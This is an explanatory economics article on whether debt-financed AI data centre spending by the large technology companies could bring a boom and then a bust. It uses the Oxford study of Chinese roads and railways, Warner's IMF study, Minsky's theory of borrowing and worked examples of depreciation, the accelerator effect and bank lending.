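# Debt-financed AI data centres: would a bust follow the boom if returns fall short?

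## What is being built, and what would make it unproductive?

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use over a network. Websites, company databases and video streaming have run from such buildings for decades. An AI data centre is more expensive and houses chips that carry out thousands of calculations in parallel to train AI models and answer their users. These chips draw more power and give off more heat than ordinary servers do. Four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Microsoft, expect their combined capital spending (capex), the money they put into long-lived assets, to exceed $700 billion in 2026, and much of it is going into AI data centres.

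Companies are borrowing part of the money to build AI data centres, which will justify their cost only if people use and pay for AI on the scale the builders expect. If they do not, the economy may boom during construction and go bust afterwards. A 2016 study of Chinese roads and railways traced this pattern to unproductive infrastructure. Whether AI data centres could repeat it depends on what the companies are building, who pays them for it, and what would count as failure.

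### Building, power and chips

An AI data centre has three layers, which wear out at very different speeds. The building is land, concrete and steel. The power supply includes the grid connection, transformers, backup generators and cooling system. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that Nvidia leads, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They sit in servers, which are stacked in cabinets called racks.

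Most of the money goes into the chips. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that one modern rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million, including its share of land, building, electrical systems and liquid cooling. The rack itself accounts for roughly $3 million of that.

Alphabet's spending splits similarly. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, according to company figures quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the big companies' results. Alphabet gives the servers and networking equipment a useful life of six years. An asset's useful life is the number of years over which it earns money, or over which the accounts assume it does. Alphabet's range for data centres is seven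 to 40 years, presumably because the term covers everything from cooling plant to the shell of the building.

Suppose an owner writes off the $3 million rack over six years and the $1.5 million spent on everything around it over 25. The rack then loses $500,000 of value a year and the rest loses $60,000, so the computers account for nearly nine tenths of the data centre's annual depreciation.

### Who builds, who uses and who pays

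Hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, do most of the building. The group usually includes Oracle as well as the four above. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 65% of the world market for cloud computing, the renting out of computing power and storage. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and then rent them out. Developers and outside investors own some sites and lease them to a technology company. Meta, for instance, owns only 20% of two projects in Texas and Louisiana that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

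The capacity goes to three kinds of user. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop frontier models, rent most of the computing power they need. Ordinary cloud customers run their own software on the machines or buy access to AI models through the cloud company. The builders use the rest for their own products, such as Google's search engine and Meta's apps.

Suppose a law firm buys subscriptions to a chatbot from an AI lab. The lab pays a cloud company for computing, either by the GPU-hour or under a negotiated contract with a minimum yearly spend. The cloud company has already paid Nvidia for chips, a contractor for the building and a utility for power. Each company's spending is the next one's revenue, so over time the law firm and customers like it have to cover all these costs. For some years, though, the lab can pay for computing with money from its investors.

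Some of those investors are the lab's own suppliers. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which rents computing from Amazon. Analysts call this circular financing. The builder then depends on the lab for both rental income and the value of its shares. These stakes can also have a large effect on reported profits. Amazon (2026) attributed a fall in its third-quarter net income mainly to the absence of the $9.5 billion gain on its Anthropic stake that it had booked a year earlier.

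Builders also rent from one another. Amazon's list of new cloud agreements for the quarter includes Meta. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Alphabet was renting extra capacity from other cloud companies, at a higher cost than its own, because it could not build fast enough. Today this is a sign of shortage, but it also means that some of each builder's demand comes from companies that are building their own capacity and may stop renting once they have it.

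### How much the companies are spending

The four largest spenders have raised their spending plans during 2026. The table shows their guidance in January and in October, after their third-quarter results. Fitzgerald collected the figures and estimated the January one for Microsoft.

| Company | 2026 capex, January guidance | 2026 capex, October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
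| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total. Carpinelli and colleagues counted $245 billion in 2024 for eight technology companies, including these four. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The one recent cut came from Microsoft, which took $5 billion off its plan because third parties delivered capacity late, so it does not point to weaker demand.

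None of the October statements that Fitzgerald quotes includes a figure for 2027. Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely, but that is his own extrapolation.

Spending on this scale has reduced free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital spending. For the four companies together, it fell to $62 billion over the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year before. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet's third-quarter capital spending equalled 121% of its operating cash flow, and the company sold notes and new shares to cover the gap (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

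These totals are an imperfect measure of AI building because they include other spending and leave out some companies that are building for AI. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, noted that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, but not all cloud computing is AI. Carpinelli and colleagues judged at the start of 2026 that conventional services probably still brought in most cloud revenue, though cloud companies do not publish a split. The table leaves out Oracle, the neoclouds and the outside owners of leased sites.

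### When an investment destroys value

Economists test a project by comparing its cost with the present value of its benefits. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime, so they shrink each future sum by a discount rate for every year of waiting. Net present value (NPV) is the present value of the benefits minus that of the costs. The benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is the first divided by the second. Take a $100 million cluster of chips that earns $30 million a year, after running costs, for four years, at a discount rate of 10%:

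Present value of benefits = 30/1.1 + 30/1.1² + 30/1.1³ + 30/1.1⁴ ≈ $95 million  
NPV = 95 − 100 = −$5 million; BCR = 95/100 = 0.95

The cluster brings in $120 million in total but still destroys value. An investment is unproductive here if its BCR is below 1. If the same chips earned the same amount each year for six years, the present value would be about $131 million and the BCR 1.31. The only difference between the two cases is how long the chips stay worth renting. Lower rents or idle machines could also push the BCR below 1.

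On one estimate, AI data centres are far from that threshold. Carpinelli and colleagues found that large cloud companies quoted between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent the equivalent of the $4.5 million rack in their study, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. At those prices, a rack in full use would pay for itself in about a year. Over six years, at a 10% discount rate, it would break even at an average rent of just over $1.2 million a year, less than a fifth of the lowest quoted price.

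That margin is almost certainly too generous. Large customers negotiate discounts from the published price, and rents for ageing chips fall as better ones arrive. Amazon's results suggest a much slower payback. Its cloud division's annualised sales rose by about $52 billion, to $184 billion, over the year to September 2026. In the last three months of that year, the division's capital spending almost matched that increase. Some of the new capacity had yet to open, so this comparison is too harsh, but it is hard to reconcile with a one-year payback across the board.

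### Why the spending raises GDP at once

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a given period. Statisticians calculate it by adding household consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. They count a new data centre as investment in the period when the work takes place, whether or not it will find customers. If it stands half empty three years later, they do not remove it from the earlier figure.

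Imports reduce how much this investment adds to American GDP. If an American company installs one of the $4.5 million racks and buys the $3 million of hardware from abroad, investment rises by $4.5 million, imports rise by $3 million, and GDP rises by $1.5 million. Imports are subtracted because the investment figure includes foreign production. In practice the American share is larger than in this example, since American firms design most of the chips that Asian factories make.

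Construction has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. A company that spends $200 billion this year and $200 billion next year supports the level of GDP in both years, but adds nothing to GDP growth in the second.

Once a data centre opens, the way its services enter GDP depends on who buys them and why. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign firm's cloud bill counts as an export. When an American carmaker rents the same machines, the rent is a business cost that enters GDP only through the value of the cars. Computing that a lab buys to train a model can count as research and development, which the national accounts treat as investment. So AI spending can enter GDP twice, when a company builds the data centre and when a lab trains a model in it, before anyone knows whether it will be profitable.

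### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about an AI bubble tend to mix up three questions that need separate answers: whether AI works, whether the builders earn their money back, and whether the wider economy suffers if they do not.

There is plenty of evidence that customers want AI. Amazon's cloud sales grew 39% in the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years, and its service for running AI models processed almost 17 times as much text as a year earlier.

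Useful technology can still lose money for its builders. Meta expects to cut the cost of running Muse, its new model, more than tenfold within a year. If every developer manages something similar, the same amount of use will need a tenth of the chips, and competition may force developers to pass the savings on to customers. The builders then depend on use growing faster than efficiency. Meta also has no tenants paying rent, so its return has to come through its own products. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue rose 26% while costs rose 68%, and operating income fell 37%.

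Current profits are a poor guide to the eventual return. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in a quarter when its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. It spent $51.4 billion on new assets but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life. Its profits therefore look better during the build-out than they will once the full depreciation charge arrives, while its cash flow looks worse because the company pays for capacity before it can sell it.

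Losses for the builders need not cause a recession. If Alphabet's shareholders paid for a data centre that earned less than expected, they would be poorer, but Alphabet's advertising business would continue. A neocloud that had borrowed to buy the same chips might default and pass the loss to its lenders. The economy could also slow without any losses, because a successful building programme had ended.

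For AI data centres to bring about a bust of the kind that the Chinese study described, several things would have to be true together:

- Construction supplies a large part of the economy's demand, so that a halt leaves a gap which other spending does not quickly fill.
- Builders pay for much of it with borrowed money, so that somebody still owes the debt if the asset disappoints.
- Returns fall short of the forecast by enough to push the BCR below 1.
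- Nobody in the chain has an adequate cushion, such as profits from other businesses, spare cash or a solvent guarantor, to absorb the loss before it reaches lenders and employers.

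## Where does the claim that overbuilding brings boom and then bust come from?

The claim comes from *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?* (2016), by Ansar, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues at the University of Oxford. They thought overbuilding was leading China towards a financial crisis, because the debts from little-used roads would remain after the construction boom ended. They had good evidence that many Chinese roads and railways cost more and carried less traffic than planned, but much less evidence that such projects endanger a whole economy, which is the point that matters most for a comparison with AI data centres.

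### Growing countries and loss-making projects

In 1998 Zeng Peiyan, the minister in charge of Chinese state planning, said that infrastructure investment had to grow by 15 to 18% a year for the economy to grow by 8%. Many economists shared the general idea that such investment raises growth. In 1989 David Aschauer had estimated from American data that 10% more public capital (government-owned assets such as roads) went with about 3% more output, according to *Public Investment as an Engine of Growth* (Warner, 2014), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. Alicia Munnell then found that American states that invested more in infrastructure tended to have higher output and faster job growth. Later estimates were smaller, and some were zero.

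Researchers who studied individual projects were more pessimistic. Don Pickrell compared forecasts with outcomes for new rail lines in eight American cities and found that officials had greatly overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated costs. Ansar and colleagues studied 245 large dams and found that nearly half could not recover their costs.

If so many projects lose money, it is hard to see how building more of them makes a country richer, unless the benefits go to people other than the owner. A toll road, for example, can lose money while it helps every factory along its route. Alternatively, growth may come first, and richer governments then build more roads. Ansar and colleagues favoured this explanation for China, quoting the economist Yasheng Huang, who pointed out that China grew fast in the 1980s with poor infrastructure, after reforms to farming and private business. They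 chose China because it looked like the best case for growth through infrastructure, so poor projects there would cast doubt on the general theory.

### What 95 roads and railways cost, and how many people used them

Reliable data on Chinese projects are scarce, so the study used loan documents from the Asian Development Bank (ADB) and the World Bank. The banks had forecast each project's cost and traffic before construction and reviewed the results afterwards. The documents covered 95 projects from 1984 to 2008, 74 of them roads and 21 conventional railways, worth about $65 billion in 2015 prices. The study compared their costs with those of 806 transport projects in rich democracies. It had no data on high-speed rail. The researchers expected projects with foreign lenders to be better run than most, so the sample probably makes China's record look better than it is.

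Three quarters of the Chinese projects went over budget. The average overrun was 30.6% after inflation, higher than the median of 18.5% because a few projects went very far over. Railways overran by 41.5% on average and roads by 27.5%. Overruns were about the same in rich democracies, but China built faster, taking 4.3 years on average compared with 6.9.

The authors used traffic as their measure of benefits and had 156 observations, most of them sections of road. In 64.7% of cases traffic fell short of the forecast, by an average of 41.2%. In the other 35.3% it exceeded the forecast, by an average of 61.4%. Together these give:

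0.647 × (−41.2%) + 0.353 × 61.4% ≈ −5%

So planners got total traffic nearly right but put much of the capacity in the wrong places, leaving some roads underused and others congested. The paper counts both errors as waste, since widening a full road costs more than building it wide at the start. That is a fair criticism of the planning, but congested roads are hardly evidence of overbuilding.

The study could compare costs with benefits for 65 projects. Planners had typically expected a benefit-cost ratio of 1.4 to 1.5. The study estimated that 55% of the projects ended up below 1 and another 17% ended up above 1 but lower than forecast. It classed only the remaining 28% as clearly productive.

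### One road in Yunnan

The study's most complete accounts are for the YuanMo expressway, a 147 km toll road through difficult terrain in southern Yunnan that the Asian Development Bank helped to finance. In 1999 the bank forecast a financial benefit-cost ratio of 1.10 at a discount rate of 10%. This ratio counts only toll revenue and spending on the road. Including benefits to the wider economy raised it to 1.5.

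Construction then cost 24% more than planned. Traffic came in 49% below forecast, and tolls were 53% lower than planned, partly because of what drivers could afford. A rough calculation, which ignores running costs and timing, shows the effect:

Revenue = (1 − 0.49) × (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.24 of the forecast  
Financial BCR ≈ 1.10 × 0.24 / 1.24 ≈ 0.2

The paper's revised figure is also 0.2. Volume and price each fell by about half, so revenue, which is volume times price, fell to about a quarter. A data centre that ran half full at half the expected rent would lose the same share of its revenue.

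The paper's benefit-cost ratio (BCR) with wider benefits included is 0.3, which looks too harsh because it is roughly what one gets by cutting all the benefits in line with toll revenue. A lower toll saves drivers what it costs the owner, so falling prices can ruin an investor while the country as a whole loses little. If the wider benefits fell only as far as traffic did, the BCR would be about 1.5 × 0.51 / 1.24, or 0.6. The road's costs would still exceed its benefits, but by much less.

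The paper assumed that traffic would not recover sharply. By May 2011, eight years after the road opened, traffic had yet to reach the forecast for the first year. The Economist (2017), in *Hunting white elephants*, reported that by 2015 it was 31% higher than the ADB had projected in 1999. That figure comes from the road's operator, but if it is right, the road did prove useful, only later than planned. The delay matters because, at the ADB's usual discount rate of 12%, a dollar of benefit eleven years after opening is worth 29 cents on opening day.

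### How many of the projects really lost money?

According to The Economist, the 55% figure assumes that every project had the same forecast benefit-cost ratio of 1.4. A project then fails if its cost overruns by more than 40%, if its traffic falls short by more than 29%, or through some mix of the two. With a higher assumed ratio, far fewer projects fail.

The margin depends on the discount rate. Most of a road's costs come early and its benefits are spread over decades, so a lower rate makes the same forecast look much better. The table gives The Economist's figures for YuanMo, and for the 65 projects if all of them had started with a similar margin.

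| Discount rate | YuanMo's forecast BCR | Share of the 65 projects that end below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (the ADB's rate) | 1.5 | 55%, assuming 1.4 for each |
| 9% | about 2 | 28% |
| 5.3% (near the government's borrowing cost) | 3 | 8% |

The lowest rate is too lenient, because a government's borrowing cost does not reflect the risk of a particular road. China was also growing so fast that the money could have earned a lot elsewhere. A rate of 9 to 12% seems more reasonable, and would put the share of failures roughly between a quarter and just over a half.

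In *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, Välilä (2024), an economist at the European Investment Bank, objects to the method itself. Välilä examined the much larger collection of projects built up by Flyvbjerg and various co-authors, which compares forecast traffic with traffic in the first year of operation. These data can show that projects cost more and attracted fewer users than expected, but they don't measure what the use was worth, so they can't show whether the benefits exceeded the costs. If planners expect benefits of four times the cost, a project can miss its forecast badly and still be worth building.

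Välilä simulated 1,000 projects with the average errors from a sample of 1,603: construction costs 43% over forecast and first-year benefits 17% under. Of these, 87.5% still had a positive NPV. But the simulated projects had a lot of room for error, because Välilä assumed that expected first-year benefits would equal 10 to 50% of the construction cost, over an economic life of 25 years. At the middle of that range and a discount rate of 7%, the forecast BCR is about 3.5, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 in the Chinese reports. The same errors would reduce a BCR of 1.4 to about 0.8.

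Ansar and colleagues also gave little weight to benefits that never reach the owner as cash. They argued that these are easy to exaggerate, often only reflect activity moved from one region to another, and cannot arise without traffic. The YuanMo road shows why this is hard to settle. *Southern Yunnan Road Development*, a project page from the Greater Mekong Subregion cooperation programme, reports that the road cut the journey from about eight hours to between two and two and a half. That is a large gain for travellers. But it also credits the project with economic growth in nearby counties between 1999 and 2003, when most of the road was still under construction.

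High-speed rail is a bigger test of the same point. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, estimated that the network brought China a net benefit of $378 billion and an annual return of 6.5%. Travellers' time accounted for $1.01 trillion of the $2.36 trillion in total benefits, so the network would show a net loss if that time were worth much less. High-speed lines were not in the 2016 sample, so the estimate does not contradict the study, but it makes it harder to generalise from 95 older projects to all Chinese infrastructure.

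### Why the forecasts err in one direction

Planners underestimate costs more often than they overestimate them, so poor forecasting alone does not explain their errors. Flyvbjerg's earlier work found no improvement in cost estimates over 70 years. Ansar and colleagues give two explanations.

One explanation for overbuilding is optimism. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described how managers imagine a project going well, overlook what could go wrong, and so promise too much. People get better at forecasting when they face similar problems often and soon learn the outcome, but few planners build enough railways to improve this way.

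Forecasts can also be wrong because planners deliberately misstate them. A planner can lower a project's estimated cost and raise its estimated revenue until it wins approval. When projects compete for money, the ones with the most distorted forecasts look best on paper and get built. This works as long as the people who make the forecast do not bear the loss when it proves wrong.

The Chinese data give some support to the incentive explanation. Projects there finished 5.9% behind schedule on average, compared with 42.7% in rich democracies, but their cost overruns were just as large. General optimism should have led planners to underestimate both time and cost. According to the study, officials may have gained more from building quickly than from building cheaply or well.

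Bias can also arise without either cause. If honest planners make random errors and the government picks the projects with the highest forecast returns, it will tend to pick projects whose returns were overestimated. Actual returns will then fall short of the forecasts on average. So repeated shortfalls do not by themselves prove that anybody lied.

### From failed projects to a fragile economy

Ansar and colleagues drew three hypotheses from their results. The first is that the typical infrastructure investment destroys value because costs run over and benefits fall short. The second is that a project's direct benefits, such as cash flow, are a better guide to its worth than wider or network benefits. The third is that poor projects lead to a build-up of debt and the risk of economic fragility. The project data are relevant to the first two, but the third is a claim about a whole country.

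They argue that building raises GDP at once, whether or not the asset is useful, but that cost overruns require more borrowing and revenue shortfalls leave less money to repay it. China's state-owned banks rolled the loans over instead of recording losses, and the central bank created money to keep the banks going. Between 2007 and 2013, China's broad money, which is mainly cash and bank deposits, grew by $12.9 trillion, more than the rest of the world's combined. On this argument, heavy debt makes financial crises more likely, and money spent on building is no longer available for better investments.

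The paper supports this with national totals. China's debt rose from $2.1 trillion in 2000 to $28.2 trillion in 2014, while the country invested $29.1 trillion in total. The paper applies its average overrun of 30.6% to all of that investment, which gives $8.9 trillion, and concludes that overruns equalled about a third of the debt.

That figure is unreliable. It extends the average overrun on 95 roads and railways to every factory and block of flats in China. It is also miscalculated, because the $29.1 trillion is what China actually spent and so already includes the overruns. Even if every investment had overrun by 30.6%, the excess would be 0.306/1.306 of the total, or $6.8 trillion. Nor does every overrun become debt, since some builders pay for it out of profits or taxes.

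Debt and investment rose together, but that does not show that bad projects caused the fragility. China also had a housing boom and a huge stimulus programme after the 2008 financial crisis. The paper does not compare provinces that overbuilt with provinces that did not, or measure growth after the projects opened. The level of debt is not decisive either, since China's was 282% of GDP, against 269% in the United States. The bust was still a prediction when the paper was written, and the project data could not test it.

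### What happened after 24 public investment booms

Warner came closer to testing the boom-and-bust sequence in an IMF study of 124 low- and middle-income countries from 1960 to 2011. He identified 24 episodes in 21 countries in which public investment rose sharply and stayed high, on average for 14 years. If new roads and dams make an economy more productive, growth should rise some years after the spending, once they open. A boost from the spending itself should instead come at once and then fade.

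An increase in public investment of five percentage points of GDP was associated with about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth in the same year. A year later the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant. When Warner added up the effects of the current year and the previous five, the total was close to zero, so there was no lasting gain in the level of GDP. Measuring the booms by growth in the public capital stock instead gave a small positive total that Warner could not reliably distinguish from zero.

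Public investment was more strongly associated with growth in data from after 1990, but the association was no longer significant without Ethiopia, which had built heavily and grown fast. Warner also found that slumps had followed many of the earlier investment drives, and that governments tended to end up financing the drives with debt.

Booms may also make projects worse. Warner suggests that when a government suddenly has more to spend, officials may revive plans that it had already rejected, because those are ready to go. Officials also have less reason to check the numbers when money is plentiful.

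The timing fits Ansar and colleagues' account of the boom, but governments tend to spend more in good years, so growth may have caused some of the investment. A total effect of zero is better evidence that the benefits don't last than that a crash follows. The sample covers only public investment and includes no rich countries, so it is at best indirect evidence about American technology companies.

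### China since 2016

Ansar and colleagues predicted that unless China built less and built better, it was heading for a financial and economic crisis that would probably spread abroad. Ansar and Flyvbjerg repeated the warning in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, an essay for CSIS, a Washington think tank, and added that some of the damage was already appearing in 2016. They gave no date for the crisis.

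China's local governments did have a debt problem. Chinese law long restricted their borrowing, so they set up companies, called local government financing vehicles, to borrow for infrastructure. The IMF put these companies' debts at about $8 trillion at the end of 2023, or 47% of China's GDP, and banks held three quarters of them. Repayment relied heavily on land sales. In 2020 the central government limited borrowing by property developers, the housing market turned down, and income from land fell. In 2023 state-owned banks began offering the vehicles 25-year loans, rolling over debts much as the 2016 study had described. Up to that year, none of the vehicles had defaulted.

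Fixed-asset investment in China was 8.1% lower in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026). Infrastructure investment fell 5.1% and property development 21.6%. The statistics bureau attributed the decline mainly to a new stage of development and industrial restructuring. Yu (2026), in *China's Fixed-Asset Investment Decline Deepens*, pointed to the property slump and a lack of funding for infrastructure. The downturn has reduced household wealth for a fifth year, according to Inquisitr's *China's fixed-asset investment falls 8.1% as factory growth slows* (2026). Industrial production still rose 4.8% in October, while retail sales rose only 0.4%, according to EconoTimes' *China's Fixed-Asset Investment Falls 8.1% Through October* (2026).

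The paper's concerns about debt and about how long China could go on building were justified. Its main forecast has not come true. Ten years on, China has had a long property slump and slower growth, but no banking collapse and no resulting international crisis. The worst of the damage began in housing, which the paper did not cover, so it does little to confirm the paper's theory about roads.

The Chinese state's role probably explains much of the difference. It controls most of the banks and many of the borrowers, so it can make lenders wait for repayment. Ansar and colleagues acknowledged that overspending need not end in a dramatic crisis. Governments can hold down interest rates and stop money leaving the country, which spreads the loss over many years and makes savers pay for it. China's experience fits this description better than it fits their conclusion that overbuilding brings boom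 and then bust.

### State roads and private data centres

Ansar and colleagues studied transport projects that a state planned and development banks helped to fund. Private companies risk their shareholders' money, but Ansar and colleagues doubt that this makes them more careful, and cite research showing that private firms also misjudge large investments. People raising money still have a motive to exaggerate when others would bear the losses.

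Computing capacity is easier to share over long distances than road space, since a data centre in Texas can serve a customer in New York. Misplaced capacity therefore matters less for AI than for roads, and total demand matters more. The Chinese planners' forecast of total demand was off by only 5%.

Chips, however, do not last long enough to make up for late demand as a road can. YuanMo's traffic may have taken more than a decade to catch up with the forecast, while Alphabet assumes a useful life of six years for its servers. A lower discount rate does not help chips much either. Cutting the rate from 12% to 5.3% doubled YuanMo's forecast BCR, but halving it from 10% to 5% raises the BCR of the earlier example, a $100 million cluster that lasts four years, only from 0.95 to 1.06.

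## Why would a shortfall in returns hurt the whole economy?

The study of Chinese roads and railways showed that many projects lost money, but not how those losses could damage the whole economy. There are two likely ways this could happen. Builders stop ordering once they have enough capacity, so the firms and workers who supplied them lose income. Builders who borrowed also still owe the money when the expected revenue fails to arrive. A recession need not follow, because people may spend more on other things as builders spend less. Economists disagree about when that happens.

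### How building can fall without anyone making a mistake

Suppose that an industry has 100 units of computing capacity, that each unit costs $1 billion, and that 20% of capacity wears out every year. Firms expect customers to need 300 units in three years, so they plan to have 167 after one year, 233 after two and 300 after three. Each year they replace what has worn out and add the growth:

Year 1: 166.7 − 0.8 × 100 = 87  
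Year 2: 233.3 − 0.8 × 166.7 = 100  
Year 3: 300 − 0.8 × 233.3 = 113

At the end of the third year, the firms learn that customers need only 200. Wear reduces capacity to 240 in year four, which is still too much, so they buy nothing. In year five capacity falls to 192 and they buy 8. From year six they buy 40 a year, just enough to replace what wears out.

Now suppose the forecast was right and demand stays at 300 units. Once the firms have finished expanding, they only have to replace 60 units a year. Their spending falls 47%, from $113 billion to $60 billion, even though every machine is busy.

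For spending to stay at $113 billion in year four, demand would have to grow by another 53 units, or 18%. If demand grew by 15%, spending would fall to $105 billion. Investment depends on how fast demand is growing, an effect economists call the accelerator, so builders could cut their orders for AI chips even while AI use was rising to a record high.

How long the slump lasts depends on how quickly the assets wear out. The table also shows a second industry with the same forecast, in which only 2% of capacity wears out each year.

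| Spending, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wear, 300 needed | 87 | 100 | 113 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20% wear, 200 needed | 87 | 100 | 113 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| 2% wear, 300 needed | 69 | 70 | 71 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2% wear, 200 needed | 69 | 70 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 2% of capacity wears out each year, the 100 units of excess capacity take about 20 years to disappear instead of two. Suppliers are hurt even when the forecast is correct, because spending falls by more than 90% once the expansion ends.

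Spending on short-lived assets recovers sooner, but the loss is concentrated in a short time. An industry with 20% wear and 200 units of demand would normally spend $40 billion a year on replacements. It spends $40 billion less than that in year four and $32 billion less in year five, a loss of $72 billion in two years. The industry with 2% wear normally spends $4 billion a year and loses that spending for 20 years, or $80 billion in total. An AI data centre combines chips that age in a few years with a building that lasts for decades. Carpinelli and colleagues count the short reinvestment cycle of AI hardware and uncertainty about demand among the medium-term risks to the American economy.

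When companies spend less on data centres, the people they were paying lose income. An electrician who no longer wires data centres eats out less and puts off buying a car, so restaurants and car dealers lose sales too. This would happen even if companies had built the data centres without borrowing.

### What changes when the builder has borrowed

The $100 million cluster of chips from the first section was supposed to earn $30 million a year for four years. If it earns only $20 million a year, an owner who paid in cash has made a bad investment but owes nothing. An owner who borrowed $80 million at 10% interest, to repay in equal instalments over the four years, owes about $25 million a year whatever the chips earn.

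At $30 million a year, the owner can pay comfortably. At $20 million it can pay the first year's interest of $8 million but not the full instalment, so it must borrow the rest. At $6 million it cannot even pay the interest. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, by the economist Hyman Minsky (1992), gives names to these positions. A hedge borrower can pay both interest and principal out of income, a speculative borrower can pay the interest but must keep renewing the loan, and a Ponzi borrower must borrow more or sell assets to pay the interest. A company can become a Ponzi borrower without committing fraud, for example because rents fell.

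Renewing a loan is harder when the asset wears out quickly. An owner that earns $20 million a year and pays all of it to the lender still owes $24 million after four years, when the chips may be worth very little. The owner of an office block in the same position could still offer the building as security. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, raises the same concern about data centres: if chip generations change quickly, the asset may stop earning before the owner has repaid the debt.

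Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity push an economy from hedge borrowing towards speculative and Ponzi borrowing. Bankers profit from lending and keep inventing new ways to do it. If the central bank then raises interest rates to fight inflation, speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, and many have to sell assets at the same time. He called some of these claims theorems, but his 1992 paper neither proves nor tests them. His categories are still useful because they distinguish borrowers by whether their income covers their payments, which the size of their debt alone does not show.

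In the simplest version of the economy Minsky described, total profits equal total investment. Wages come back to firms when workers spend them, and when one firm buys a machine from another, the seller gains revenue but the buyer doesn't count the purchase as a cost straight away. So when builders cut their spending, other companies earn less profit, including some with debts to repay. In a fuller version, profits equal investment plus the government's deficit, so a larger deficit can make up some of the loss. Minsky thought that big modern governments had made a collapse like that of 1929 to 1933 less likely.

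### How one borrower's trouble becomes other people's

Forced sales are one way a shortfall could spread from one company to others. A neocloud that cannot renew its loans may have to sell its chips, and the buyers who know how to use them are mostly other data-centre owners. In a glut those owners have idle machines of their own, so they will pay only a low price. That price then becomes the market value of everyone else's chips. Even an owner that has never missed a payment may then have chips worth less than its loan and a lender that won't renew it.

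Borrowers who avoid default can still do damage through debt overhang, which makes indebted companies pass up good projects. Suppose a company must repay $100 million next year and its data centres will be worth only $70 million by then. Spending $10 million on better cooling would be certain to raise their value by $15 million, to $85 million, but the lenders would take all $85 million. The shareholders would pay $10 million and get nothing, so they would refuse.

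Both sides would gain if the lenders reduced the debt to $74 million. The shareholders would then spend $10 million and keep $11 million, and the lenders would get $74 million instead of $70 million. One bank can agree to this over a few meetings, but agreement is much harder among dozens of bondholders, each of whom would prefer the others to accept the loss. Until the lenders and shareholders reach a deal, a company in this position passes up worthwhile investments, and its suppliers lose the orders.

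Lenders can also carry the losses to people who have nothing to do with the failed projects. Picture a bank with $100 billion of loans, of which $10 billion is its own capital and the rest comes from depositors, and suppose that it wants to keep its capital at 10% of its loans. If it loses $4 billion on data centres, it has $96 billion of loans and $6 billion of capital. To get back to 10% without raising new money, it must shrink its loans to $60 billion:

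Cut in lending = 96 − 6/0.10 = $36 billion

A $4 billion loss has reduced credit by $36 billion, including some loans to farmers and shopkeepers. The size of that reduction depends heavily on how much of its lending the lender funds with its own money. A fund that put up half of every loan itself could restore its ratio after the same loss by lending $4 billion less. The harm to the economy may therefore depend as much on who holds the debt as on how much debt there is.

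There is evidence that this happened after the American housing crash. Rognlie, Shleifer and Simsek (2018), in *Investment Hangover and the Great Recession*, cite research showing that financial institutions with housing losses cut their lending to firms and households. Homeowners who had borrowed against rising house prices also had to reduce their debts. Rognlie and his co-authors accept both explanations for the recession but think they are incomplete, because house building stayed low long after car sales and business investment had recovered.

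### Why doesn't the rest of the economy take up the slack?

When builders stop hiring, the electricians, steel and money they used become available to everyone else. It is not obvious why these should go unused, and economists have argued about it since at least the 1930s.

The Austrian school, whose best-known members were Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, blames a slump on the boom before it. In its theory, a central bank holds interest rates too low, and businesses start long projects that look profitable only because borrowing is cheap. Mises called this malinvestment, meaning investment in the wrong things rather than too much investment overall. Firms commit so many resources to the early stages of projects that too few are left to finish them. In the slump, businesses abandon these projects and the resources move elsewhere. Hayek opposed government attempts to revive demand in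 a slump because he thought they would only delay this shift.

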